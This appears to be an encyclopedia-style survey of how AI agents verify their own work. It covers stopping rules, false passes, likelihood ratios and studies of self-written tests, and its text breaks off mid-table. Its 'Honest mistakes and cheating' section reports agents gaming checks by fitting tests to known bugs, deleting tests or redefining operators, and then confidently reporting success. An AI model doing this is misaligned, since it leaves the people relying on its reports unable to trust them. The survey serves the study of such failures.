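# Self-confirming and weak checks by AI agents

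## What a check by an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop and sees the results of its actions. The tools can be a command line, a database connection, a web browser or a robot arm. People give agents whole tasks, such as repairing a program or cleaning up customer records. Before reporting that it has finished, an agent nearly always checks its work in some way, such as by running tests, reopening a file or querying the service it has just changed. Whoever receives the report has to decide how much to rely on that check.

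In a check, an agent compares an observation with an expected result to accept or reject a claim about the environment state, which is the actual state of the files, database, service or physical scene that the agent works on. A false pass occurs when the check passes although the claim is false, and a false alarm occurs when it fails although the claim is true. Many checks by agents are ritual checks, which would give the same result whether the claim was true or false, so they add a reassuring line to the record but no information about the work.

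Software testers have written about these errors since the 1970s. Most of the evidence on AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

### The loop and how a run ends

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model then outputs either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a message to the user. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The run ends when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool. By then, most of what the agent has produced is in files on the user's machine, and the closing message is a statement about those files.

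Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models) describes a small example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent then writes a closing message with no tool call in it. This message ends the run, and would have done so even if the three tests were still failing. Anthropic tells developers to read a field in the final record to learn whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. Because the run ends this way, "success" in that field can mean little more than that the run ended normally.

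GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the company's Copilot command-line agent, states that "The model is the decision-maker for when to stop." The Copilot program emits one signal whenever the loop ends, and a separate task-complete signal only if the model asks for it. When the agent works unattended and stops without the second signal, the program sends the model a message telling it to continue until it has fully completed the task. This discourages early stopping, but the model still declares the task complete, and according to GitHub the program makes no hidden calls to check that claim.

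Other frameworks differ mainly in how the model signals that it is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares the stopping rules of seventeen widely used frameworks, chosen for coverage rather than at random. In some, a reply without a tool call ends the run; in others, the model calls a special completion tool or writes an agreed keyword. These signals all come from the model, whereas limits on turns or spending come from the harness. The paper classes those limits as a backstop, "not evidence of task completion". The model also declares when it is finished in *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to control robots. The agent judges from camera images, contact feedback and the robot's state whether it has done the job, then ends the episode with a call that includes a report and a claim of success or failure. The claim is sometimes false. If the budget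 runs out first, the agent makes no claim, and the benchmark counts such cases separately from mistaken claims.

A model very often stops because of its own last check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on command-line tasks. After forming a complete solution, the agents checked it in 99.53 per cent of cases, although their standing instructions never told them to. Only checks in which the agent obtained evidence counted; simply declaring the work done did not. The study is a preprint and used a single harness, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

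*DeployBench* (2026), also a preprint, tested five models on installing and running the software behind research papers. Of 181 failed runs, the agent itself ended 102, and a time or step limit ended the others. The share ended by the agent varied widely between models (42 of 47 failures for GPT-5.4-Mini, 5 of 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). For three of the models, the paper reports that the agent had run a meaningful check just before stopping in all 32 of the failures it ended itself, but it had tested the wrong target, checked less than the benchmark's own test did, or overlooked a requirement of the task.

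Some designs take the stopping decision away from the model that did the work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes runs in which a separate evaluator model tests a stated condition each time Claude tries to stop, whereas in ordinary runs Claude stops when it judges the task complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which the agent submits a certificate of completion and a deterministic program checks it against the task's terms and a log of what happened. Both designs still require someone to define what "complete" means.

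### The five parts

Luo and colleagues present one run in which a check led the agent to find and fix an error. The agent had to finish an incomplete proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler verifies mathematical proofs, and produce the compiled file. It wrote a full proof, ran the compiler and listed the directory. The compiler reported an error at line 13, and there was no compiled file. The agent rewrote the faulty step, ran both commands again, saw an exit code of 0 and the compiled file, and stopped. The benchmark's official evaluator, which the agent could not see, rejected the first version of the proof and accepted the last.

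One can take this check apart as follows, and the same five parts turn up in any other.

1. The claim is the statement under test. Here it is that the file contains a complete proof which compiles.
2. The observation is what the agent looks at: the compiler's output and the directory listing.
3. The expected result is what the observation should show if the claim is true, together with the source for that. An exit code of 0 and a compiled file are what the task and the compiler require, and the agent had no say in either.
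4. The comparison sets the observation against the expected result. A test program often does this and prints "pass" or "fail"; in the Coq run the agent read the output itself.
5. The decision is what follows, for example a repair, a second look or the end of the run.

A comparison does not always give a yes or a no. Luo and colleagues use a third outcome, "unresolved", for checks that crash or time out. An agent that counts a timeout as a pass makes an error in the decision, even if it did the other four parts of the check well.

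Writing the claim out in full is useful because the Coq compiler verifies whatever theorem the file contains. A valid proof of an easier theorem would have produced the same exit code and the same kind of compiled file. The check therefore fully supports the claim that the file compiles, but it supports the claim that the file proves what the user asked for only if the agent left the theorem's statement unchanged, as it did in this run.

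### An invented example: closing old tickets

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to close every support ticket that has had no reply for 30 days or more, and to write the rule as a tested function so that the job can run again next month. Of the 1,000 open tickets, 226 qualify. The agent misreads the rule as "more than 30 days" and writes and tests a function on that reading. It closes 212 tickets and reports that all overdue tickets are closed and all tests pass. The 14 tickets that have had no reply for exactly 30 days stay open.

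The agent tested its function with three values: 29, 30 and 31 days.

| Part | In the agent's test | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The function applies the company's rule | The agent's reading of the request |
| Observation | The function answers no, no, yes | The agent's code |
| Expected result | No, no, yes | The agent's reading of the request |
| Comparison | Three matches out of three | The test program |
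| Decision | Accept the function and close the tickets it selects | The agent |

Only the comparison comes from outside the agent, and matching three answers against three expected ones is the step least likely to go wrong. If the agent had reread the company's wording, it would have set the expected result for 30 days to yes, and the test would have failed. The tests also cover only one of the report's two claims, the one about the function. To check the other, that all overdue tickets are closed, the agent would have to look in the ticket system.

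### The test oracle problem

Software testers have long faced the problem in the third row of the table. They call a means of judging whether an observed result is correct an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the test oracle problem. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, dealt with programs that have no oracle or whose correct output is too hard to work out in practice. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed later work in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden and observe that researchers had put far more effort into generating test inputs automatically than into judging the outputs. When no specification or other automatic source can serve as the oracle, the last resort is a person who knows informally what the program should do.

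Barr and colleagues also give definitions that fit agents well. Testing means doing something to a system and then observing it. An oracle D accepts or rejects the result, though it may have no answer for some cases. The ideal oracle G, the ground truth, always gives the right answer, but nobody can know it except in trivial cases. For a test a, D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything D accepts is correct, so it never gives a false pass. D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is correct, so it never gives a false alarm. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

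The agent's test for a ticket at exactly 30 days accepts the wrong answer, "no", and would reject the right answer, "yes". If a colleague later corrected the function, the test would fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

Imperfect oracles can still be useful. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats them as heuristics that help a tester decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision. A person testing a program can also fall back on knowing what the program is for. A company that delegates the whole task to an agent leaves that judgment to the agent too, unless the company itself determines part of the expected result.

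### How a check loses the power to fail

The ticket job shows three common ways for this to happen:

- The agent runs its finished function on 30 days, sees "no", and copies "no" into the test as the expected result.
- The agent writes a summary that reads "212 of 212 overdue tickets closed" and then rereads the summary to confirm that none remain.
- Having seen 212 closures go through, the agent settles on the assertion that it has closed at least one ticket, which holds under almost any reading of the rule.

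Each of these checks would pass whether the 14 tickets were open or closed. They may still be useful for checking other claims. For example, a test copied from the code will fail if somebody later changes the function's behaviour by accident. But it cannot reveal the misreading, because the code and the test both contain it.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) calls the specification S and the agent's interpretation of it Ŝ. The agent derives both its program and its tests from Ŝ, and revises until the tests pass. If Ŝ differs from S, the program and tests can agree with each other while both disagree with S. In the ticket example, where d is the number of days without a reply, S is d ≥ 30 and Ŝ is d > 30, so in whole days they differ only at d = 30. An agent can therefore miss the fault even if it takes its expected results straight from the company's wording, because tests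 at 10 and 60 days would pass under either reading. Sion and April list such incomplete testing as a separate failure, since it also affects an agent that has understood the specification perfectly. The agent tests only what it thought of, so a later change can break the rest unnoticed.

### Honest mistakes and cheating

Everything described so far can happen when an agent acts in good faith. A shared misreading, for example, requires no incentive to cheat. But agents also cheat, by making a check pass without doing the task. Sion and April explain that once passing the tests ends the loop, the tests act as a reward, and far more programs pass a given set of tests than satisfy the specification behind it.

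A mistaken check and a deliberately fitted one can leave the same record. Suppose that one agent misread the ticket rule, while another read it correctly, noticed that its function skipped 14 tickets, and wrote the test's expected result for 30 days to match the function. Both leave a function with "more than 30" in it, a matching test that passes, and a confident report. The model's reasoning might distinguish the two cases if the record preserves it, but readers often have only part of it. In the sample Codex data that Bolin prints, the reasoning appears as a short summary and an encrypted block. The distinction matters because showing the first agent a ticket at exactly 30 days will probably be enough to correct the error, while the second agent may find another way to get a passing test.

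Researchers have separated the two by building tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. Sion and April describe one such benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the specifications, so any pass shows that the agent took a shortcut. The recorded shortcuts range from deleting tests to redefining what an operator does. An agent can pass the ticket job honestly, so a passing run does not show the agent's motive.

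## How much a passed check tells you

An agent that misread the ticket rule and an agent that fitted its test to a known mistake both give the company a passed check. That pass should raise the company's confidence in a claim only to the extent that the check is more likely to pass when the claim is true than when it is false.

### Two error rates and one ratio

Two error rates describe any check that ends in a pass or a failure: the false pass rate, written P(pass | false), and the false alarm rate, P(fail | true), where the bar stands for "if the claim is". A true claim therefore passes with probability P(pass | true) = 1 − P(fail | true). The likelihood ratio of a pass, L, compares the two chances of passing:

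L = P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability that a reader gives the claim before seeing the check. It is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a pass = L × odds before the check

Suppose the company expects the agent to get a job like the ticket job right 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. A check that passes 90 per cent of correct jobs and 30 per cent of wrong ones has an L of 3, so a pass raises the odds that the job is right to 9 to 2, or about 82 per cent. If the agent only rereads its own summary, correct and wrong jobs are equally likely to pass, so L is 1 and the company's estimate should stay at 60 per cent. The same is true of any ritual check, however often the agent repeats it.

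L can also be less than 1. *ACES* (2026), which ranks candidate programs using model-written tests, subtracts P(pass | false) from P(pass | true). It classes a test as informative if the difference is positive, uninformative if it is zero and misleading if it is negative. The agent's test for a ticket at exactly 30 days is misleading because only the wrong function passes it. *ACES* also notes that a test can be incorrect and still informative. For example, a test that required the agent to close the oldest tickets first, which the company never asked for, would fail some correct programs, but it would still help if it failed far more of the wrong ones.

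Calculating L requires the pass rate among correct programs as well as incorrect ones. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 runs in which the agent's program failed an independent evaluation, in some cases after passing the agent's own checks. These runs can show how checks go wrong, but they aren't enough to calculate L because they include only incorrect programs.

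### Risky predictions and severe tests

Philosophers of science reached a similar criterion by asking when an observation supports a theory. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he explained the case at once by his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper noticed that the theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it equally as well as a man who dies trying to save one, so one more case that fitted it meant very little. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and photographs without that shift would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, and that a genuine test of a theory is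 an attempt to refute it.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned this idea into a requirement on statistical tests. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data warrant a hypothesis H only if H agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. A ritual check meets the first condition but not the second. Similarly, Mayo (2004) holds that a test's failure to detect an error indicates that the error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it had it been present.

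Mayo nevertheless objects to using the likelihood ratio alone as the measure of evidence, and both of her reasons matter for agents. One is that the ratio does not reflect how the tester chose the test or hypothesis. Suppose an agent writes three checks, each of which passes 90 per cent of correct work and 40 per cent of wrong work, and reports only one that passed. If the checks err independently, at least one will pass for 99.9 per cent of correct work and 78 per cent of wrong work, so L drops from 2.25 to about 1.3. Bayes' rule gives the right answer if the reader applies it to the whole procedure, but this requires a record that includes the discarded attempts.

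Mayo's other reason is that a hypothesis and its rival may not cover every possibility. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the ratio for "90 per cent of swans are white" against it is infinite, but one swan is barely a test of the 90 per cent figure. Similarly, tests at 10 and 60 days rule out a function that closes every ticket, but a function that wrongly uses "more than 30" passes both. P(pass | false) is an average over all the ways the work could be wrong, weighted by how likely each is, so a reader who considers only crude mistakes will set it too low.

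### Measuring the checks of ten agents

Researchers can estimate the two rates by planting known faults, or by comparing agents' checks with an independent verdict on the same work. Luo and colleagues made this comparison on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with an official evaluator that tests whether the environment satisfies the task. They ran ten models three times on every task and obtained 2,669 usable records.

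The official score at the end of a run does not reveal whether an earlier check was right, because the agent may have repaired its work in between. The researchers therefore reconstructed the work as it stood when the agent first checked it:

1. Three language models, acting as judges, read each record without its official score. They located the tool call after which the agent first had a complete solution, right or wrong, that it could have submitted.
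2. The judges classified the first round of checks after that point, up to the first repair, as exposing an error, exposing none or giving no usable result.
3. The researchers replayed the recorded commands up to that tool call in a fresh environment and ran the official evaluator on the result.
4. They compared the evaluator's verdict with the outcome of the agent's checks, and then looked at whether the final solution was correct.

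The replay gave a valid verdict in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts. These are the averages over the ten models:

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were correct | 31.93% | 12.02–49.24% |
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Correct solutions that passed | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
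| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Failed solutions that were wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

Nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed the check, and a solution that passed was about as likely to be wrong as right. Agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Models that repaired more also finished with more correct solutions (the correlation across the ten models was 0.98), though this may only mean that more capable models do better at both.

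The figures depend on the judges. On 20 records that people had reviewed, the three judges were 77 to 87 per cent accurate. In 74 per cent of runs, all three agreed exactly on where the first complete solution appeared. One of them, GLM-5.2, was also among the ten models under test. The judges counted an error as exposed if the command output showed it, even if the agent overlooked it, so agents may have noticed fewer errors than the 61 per cent suggests. But an agent that found its mistake in a later round of checks counted as having missed it.

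The judges in this study recorded a pass even when the agent confirmed only that a required file existed, as long as nothing else in that round showed a fault. The averages therefore mix thorough checks with ones that established very little. They also come from one harness, Terminus-2, and give each model equal weight, so they are a starting point for estimating how another agent would behave but don't replace measuring it.

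### From a pass to a probability

The false pass rate in the study is about 0.39, ignoring the fewer than 1 per cent of checks that gave no usable result. L is therefore about 0.90/0.39, or 2.3. A pass then raises a prior of 30 per cent (odds of 3 to 7) to about 50 per cent, and a prior of 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) to about 90 per cent.

At the study's average accuracy, 319 of 1,000 first solutions are correct and 681 are wrong. The checks pass 288 of the correct solutions and 263 of the wrong ones, so about 52 per cent of the solutions that pass are correct. The measured figure is 51.52 per cent, which differs slightly because the study averages over models.

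The chance that a passed solution is correct depends heavily on the prior, as two of the ten models show. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest, caught 70 per cent of its wrong solutions when it checked them, while GPT-5.5 caught only 50 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a pass has an L of 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.8 for GPT-5.5. Yet 64 per cent of GPT-5.5's passed solutions were correct, against 30 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, because GPT-5.5 got 49 per cent of its first solutions right and Qwen3.5-9B only 12 per cent. Most of the reason to trust GPT-5.5's passed work is therefore its record on such tasks. GPT-5.5 may catch a smaller share of its mistakes because a stronger model makes fewer crude ones, and the rest are harder to catch.

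### Why a failed check was better evidence

A failure also has a likelihood ratio, P(fail | false) / P(fail | true). In Luo and colleagues' study, it is about 6.3 (0.61/0.10, with both figures rounded). A failure multiplied the odds that the work was wrong by 6.3, while a pass multiplied the odds that it was right by only 2.3. This is probably because most of these checks were narrow. A narrow check misses any fault outside the part it examines, but correct work seldom fails it.

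The base rate also partly explains why 92.65 per cent of the solutions that failed the checks were wrong, since 68 per cent of all first solutions were wrong. If an agent with the same checks got 80 per cent of its first solutions right, only about 61 per cent of the solutions that failed would be wrong. Such an agent should look for a fault in the check as well as in the work before it changes anything.

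False alarms quickly weaken a failed check as evidence that the work is wrong. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that could reject an agent's work at the end of a run. On retail tasks it rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61 per cent) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17 per cent). The detection rate is almost the same as in the TerminalBench study, but the verifier raised more false alarms, so the ratio for a failure is only 3.5. The ratio for a pass is about 2.1. In a small pilot on airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61 per cent of wrong results (25 of 41), but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, which lowers both ratios to about 1.5.

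Readers who compare such studies should look at what each rate is a share of. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* gives a false-pass rate of 20.96 per cent for the retail tasks, which is 48 false passes out of all 229 runs. As a share of the 137 wrong results, which is what L requires, the same 48 come to 35 per cent. (The verifier let 54 wrong results through, but in six of these the agent had not claimed to be finished.)

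A check that rejects everything is as uninformative as one that passes everything, because its ratio for failures is 1. *VerifierBench* (2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to write programs that would pass or fail any proposed solution. Programs that rejected every solution they were run on accounted for 87.9 to 96.0 per cent of the false rejections in the records analysed. In some cases the agent had added a requirement that was not in the task, and its own trial runs had never shown that a valid solution could pass.

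### Tests as noisy sensors

When an agent writes a test, the test may be wrong as well as the program. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives a condition that must hold for a passed test to raise confidence in the program. If p is the probability that the test passes on correct code and r is its average coverage, the share of the program that it runs, then p must exceed 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 80 per cent at a coverage of 0.25 and 50 per cent at full coverage. But running a faulty line does not always expose the fault. If the ticket function were a single line, one test at 10 days would cover it completely and still pass under either reading of the rule.

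Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, go further and treat each test as a noisy sensor. BACE is a system that generates many programs and many tests for one task, runs them all against each other and keeps two sets of beliefs: how likely each program is to be correct, and how likely each test is to be valid. A correct program always passes a valid test. The other three combinations can also end in a pass, and Silva and Perera assign a probability to each:

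- A correct program passes an invalid test with probability 0.1.
- A wrong program passes a valid test with probability 0.2.
- A wrong program passes an invalid test with probability 0.25.

If b is the current belief that the test is valid, the likelihood ratio of a pass is

L = (b + 0.1(1 − b)) / (0.2b + 0.25(1 − b))

BACE gives its first programs and tests a starting belief of 20 per cent; a later one, which it derives from earlier ones, starts at the lowest belief among those it came from. A program at 20 per cent would move as follows after one pass, if the system applied the update at full strength:

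| Belief that the test is valid | L of a pass | New belief in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 16% |
| 20% | 1.17 | 23% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 53% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 56% |

A pass counts against the program if BACE gives the test less than about a 16 per cent chance of being valid. An invalid test expects a wrong answer, which a wrong program is more likely to give than a correct one. For example, the misread ticket function passes the test that contains the same misreading. The first tests start barely above 16 per cent, so they have hardly any influence until they have been passed by programs that BACE already rates as probably correct.

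BACE starts by treating the one to three worked examples in the task description as certainly valid. It rules out any program that fails one of them. When a program passes, BACE gives more credence to the generated tests that the program also passes. Without these examples, wrong programs and wrong tests could keep confirming each other.

Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 programming problems. With GPT-OSS-120b, it solved 72.5 per cent, compared with 67.5 per cent for the best competing system and 57.5 per cent for the model alone. AgentCoder, an earlier system that treats generated tests as the truth, solved 52.1 per cent, so fully trusting the tests was worse than having none. The comparison is weaker evidence for the sensor model itself, because results varied by several points between runs and none of the reduced versions they tested kept the evolving programs and tests while removing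 the belief calculation. They also chose the three probabilities by trying out values, without measuring how often real tests give misleading results.

BACE multiplies the ratios from different tests by adding their logarithms. This is valid only if the tests err independently of one another, given whether the program is correct. Three independent passes with an L of 2.3 would raise a prior of 30 per cent to about 85 per cent. If all three tests are based on the same misreading of the task, the second and third add almost nothing, and the belief should stay near the 50 per cent reached after the first pass.

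### When a cheap check is enough

A pass that leaves a 90 per cent probability that the work is correct may be good enough for tidying old tickets but far too little for paying invoices. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study when to rely on a weak check and when to use a stronger one. A weak verifier uses few resources to give each answer a score between 0 and 1. A strong verifier, such as a human inspector, uses many more, and they treat its verdict as the truth. For each answer, the system can accept, reject or consult the strong verifier. If the weak scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct, the best policy needs only two thresholds. The system rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and consults the strong verifier about those in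 between.

The thresholds follow from the losses assigned to reviews and mistakes. Suppose a human review counts as a loss of 1 unit, accepting a wrong job as 20, and rejecting a correct one as 4. If the job is correct with probability w, accepting it has an expected loss of 20(1 − w) and rejecting it has an expected loss of 4w. Accepting therefore has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.95, rejecting does when w is below 0.25, and human review does in between.

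With these invented costs and the error rates from the TerminalBench study, one can see when an agent's own check would change what the company does. Without the check, the company would review the work at all three of these priors:

| Prior | After a pass | After a failure | Reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50%, review | 6%, reject | 46% |
| 80% | 90%, review | 39%, review | None |
| 92% | 96%, accept | 65%, review | 86% |

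At 80 per cent the check is as informative as in the other two rows, but neither result moves the probability past a threshold, so the company might as well skip the check and review everything. At 30 per cent only a failed check saves work, and at 92 per cent only a passed check does.

Calibration alone does not make a verifier useful. Kiyani and colleagues give the example of a verifier that scores every answer with the overall share of correct answers. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but do not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A useful verifier must also be sharp, meaning it often gives scores near 0 or 1.

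In practice nobody knows beforehand how far to trust the scores, so Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as the strong verifier's verdicts come in. It aims to keep the two error rates close to limits the user chooses. It also sends the strong verifier a small random share of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected outright. Without these spot checks, a system that accepted nearly everything would get almost no strong verdicts and could not detect that it was accepting too much.

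On small Sudoku puzzles, where the verifiers judged each step, strong verification of every step solved 44.2 per cent of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1 per cent with 2.87 strong checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6 per cent. On the hardest group of mathematics problems, the weak scores were less decisive and the algorithm reduced the number of strong checks by less. It got 60 per cent of problems correct with 2 strong checks per problem, while strong verification got 63.5 per cent correct with 2.8.

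The limit on wrong acceptances applies to the share of wrong answers that the system accepts. If most answers are wrong, even a low share can leave many errors among the accepted ones. The limit is also guaranteed only on average over all answers, so the system could meet it while accepting too many wrong answers of one particular kind.

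## Where the expected result comes from

How often a check wrongly passes depends largely on where its expected result comes from. An agent can look for it in the task text, a worked example or another program, or ask a person who knows the answer. It can also take the expected result from its own finished code, which is always available but is the source least likely to expose a mistake.

### How a test comes to mirror the code

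In the ticket job, the agent's test could have picked up the misreading in the following way:

1. The company asks the agent to close every ticket that has had no reply for 30 days or more. The agent reads this as "more than 30 days".
2. It writes a function that closes a ticket when d > 30.
3. It starts writing tests and chooses 30 days as one input, because mistakes are common at boundaries.
4. To fill in the expected result, it reads the function, sees that 30 is not greater than 30, and concludes that the ticket should stay open.
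5. It asserts that a ticket with no reply for 30 days stays open, runs the test and sees a pass.

The mistake occurs in step 1, and in step 4 the agent misses its best chance to catch it. By then it has picked the one input for which the two readings give different results, and it reasons correctly about the code. But it needed to know what the company wanted done with a 30-day ticket, and it only worked out what the function does with one.

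Language models are prone to this because they generate each word from the text before it. When a model writes tests for code it has just written, that text includes the code, even if the model never reopens the file. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) uses the term "error propagation" for when a fault in the code reappears in the test, so that the two agree.

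### The coding-before-testing experiment

Konstantinou and colleagues measured this effect in a preprint from July 2026. They used five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, three public benchmarks with about 2,300 Python tasks in total. Each model wrote ten solutions per task, and the researchers ran every solution against the benchmark's tests. Among the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, they dropped any that failed more than half of the tests and kept the one for each task that failed the fewest, so the remaining faults were fairly hard to find.

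The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. They could repair a test that did not compile but could not change an assertion after seeing the result. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

One comparison imitated an ordinary coding session. The model received the task, the faulty program stood in the conversation as its own answer, and the user then asked for tests. In the other condition, the model wrote its tests in a fresh conversation that contained only the task. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, against about 25 per cent for tests written from the task alone. All five models did better without the code, by between 7.9 and 17.7 percentage points, and each difference was statistically significant. (These five differences average 12.7 points, although the paper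 gives the average as 11.7.)

The researchers also ran a comparison in which every conversation was fresh and only the prompt varied. Adding the faulty code to the task description cut detection by an average of 13.2 points, with drops ranging from 9.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 18.2 for GPT-4.1-mini. Removing the task description, leaving only the code, lowered detection by a further 1.9 points, a difference that was not significant for any model. The models apparently made little use of the task description when they could also see the code. An agent may therefore get little protection from still having the company's wording in its conversation.

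Asking the model to reason more did not help. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. In chain-of-verification, it drafts the tests and then answers questions meant to expose mistakes in them. When the model could see the code, the fault detection rate with either method was about 13 or 14 points lower than for tests written from the task alone. Showing it the code without either method had lowered the rate by about the same amount. A third method, in which the model first summarised the code in words, did slightly worse. More reasoning about a faulty program can simply produce a more careful description of what the program does.

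### Why the tests missed the faults

Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explained the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the task alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Average line coverage was about 95 per cent or higher in every condition except code alone.

Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often the tests triggered a fault, meaning that they used an input on which the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs. Tests written from the task alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. The researchers think the likely explanation is that the other tests more often triggered a fault and then asserted the wrong answer, as the ticket test does at 30 days. They did not examine the assertions one by one to confirm this.

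Even a vague task description was a better source of expected results than faulty code. On MBPP, the researchers weakened each description in three ways. Tests written from the weakened descriptions detected, on average, 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description together with the code.

Even so, tests written from the task alone missed three faults out of four. The experiment also gives little information about false alarms, because it included only faulty programs. If none of the tests ever rejected correct code, a pass from tests written after the code would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.86, or about 1.2, and would raise a 60 per cent prior that the code is correct to 64 per cent. For tests written from the task, the ratio would be 1/0.75, or about 1.3, and the same prior would rise to 67 per cent. Easier faults would give higher ratios, but writing tests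 without seeing the code is not enough to make them a strong check.

### What the tester needs to know

A tester who never sees the code still has to know the right answer. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They wrote eight small programming tasks whose descriptions left some rules unstated. One task was to limit a number to a given range, and its description omitted what should happen if the lower limit exceeds the upper one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from these descriptions, of which 30 were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests under several conditions, always without seeing the programs.

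| What the tester received | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The description | 0 |
| The description, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The description, and an instruction to list the required behaviours first | 2 |
| The description, and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The description and the full rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The description and the full rules, as a list with one test for each | 30 |

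More tests and more planning added very little, while the rules made a large difference even when written as a plain paragraph. The instruction to test edge cases worked for obvious ones. All six programs that accepted a page number below 1 failed these tests, but only two of the six that accepted a lower limit greater than the upper limit failed them.

Knowing the rules also prevented false alarms. On three trickier tasks, the tester with the edge-case instruction wrongly rejected correct code in 33 per cent of its checks, while the tester with the rules never did. One task was to turn a column number into spreadsheet letters. In all three of its attempts, the tester without the rules tried column 0 and assumed that the function must report an error, but the correct program returns an empty string. An agent that trusted this test would have changed correct code. In another task, the tester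 expected one hour to appear as "1h 0m 0s", but an unstated rule required "1h". The repair step then changed the program towards the wrong format.

Haeri and Ghelichi then damaged the rules on purpose. Without the rules about invalid input, the tests detected only 6 of the 30 faulty programs, though the remaining expected results were all correct. When a wrong rule that described the faulty behavior as correct was added, the tests still detected all 30 because the correct rule was also on the list, but 15 of the 87 tests expected a wrong answer. Even with a correct rule, the tester sometimes missed the fault. Given the rule that a chunk size must be at least 1, it tried a size of 0, which the program rejected, and missed the faulty handling of −1.

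One objection is that the tester had information that the programmer lacked. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden tests used to judge the programs went beyond the listed rules, and that the tester without the list knew to look for edge cases. But a company that had such a list would normally give it to the coding agent too, which would prevent some of these faults. The benefit was also limited to rules missing from the description. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, all 45 valid programs were correct, so there were no faults to detect, and on HumanEval+ the advantage disappeared. Most of the tasks were small functions that the researchers had written.

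The ticket job differs from these tasks because the company did state its rule and the agent misread it. A list from the company with the entry "a ticket with no reply for exactly 30 days closes" would correct the misreading, but if the agent wrote the list itself, it would probably repeat the mistake.

### Writing the tests first

An agent can keep its code from influencing its tests by writing the tests first. Programmers call this test-driven development, and they usually also check that each new test fails before they write the code. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. The agent writes tests for a missing function, then the function itself, runs the tests, and can then revise both for up to ten rounds. The researchers tried it on 455 functions from eight Python projects. They counted a function as correct if it passed the project's own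 tests, which the agent could not see or run.

They also ran reduced versions of the system, which show what the tests contributed:

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in one attempt, no tests | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Code with repeated self-review, no tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, then only the code can change | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
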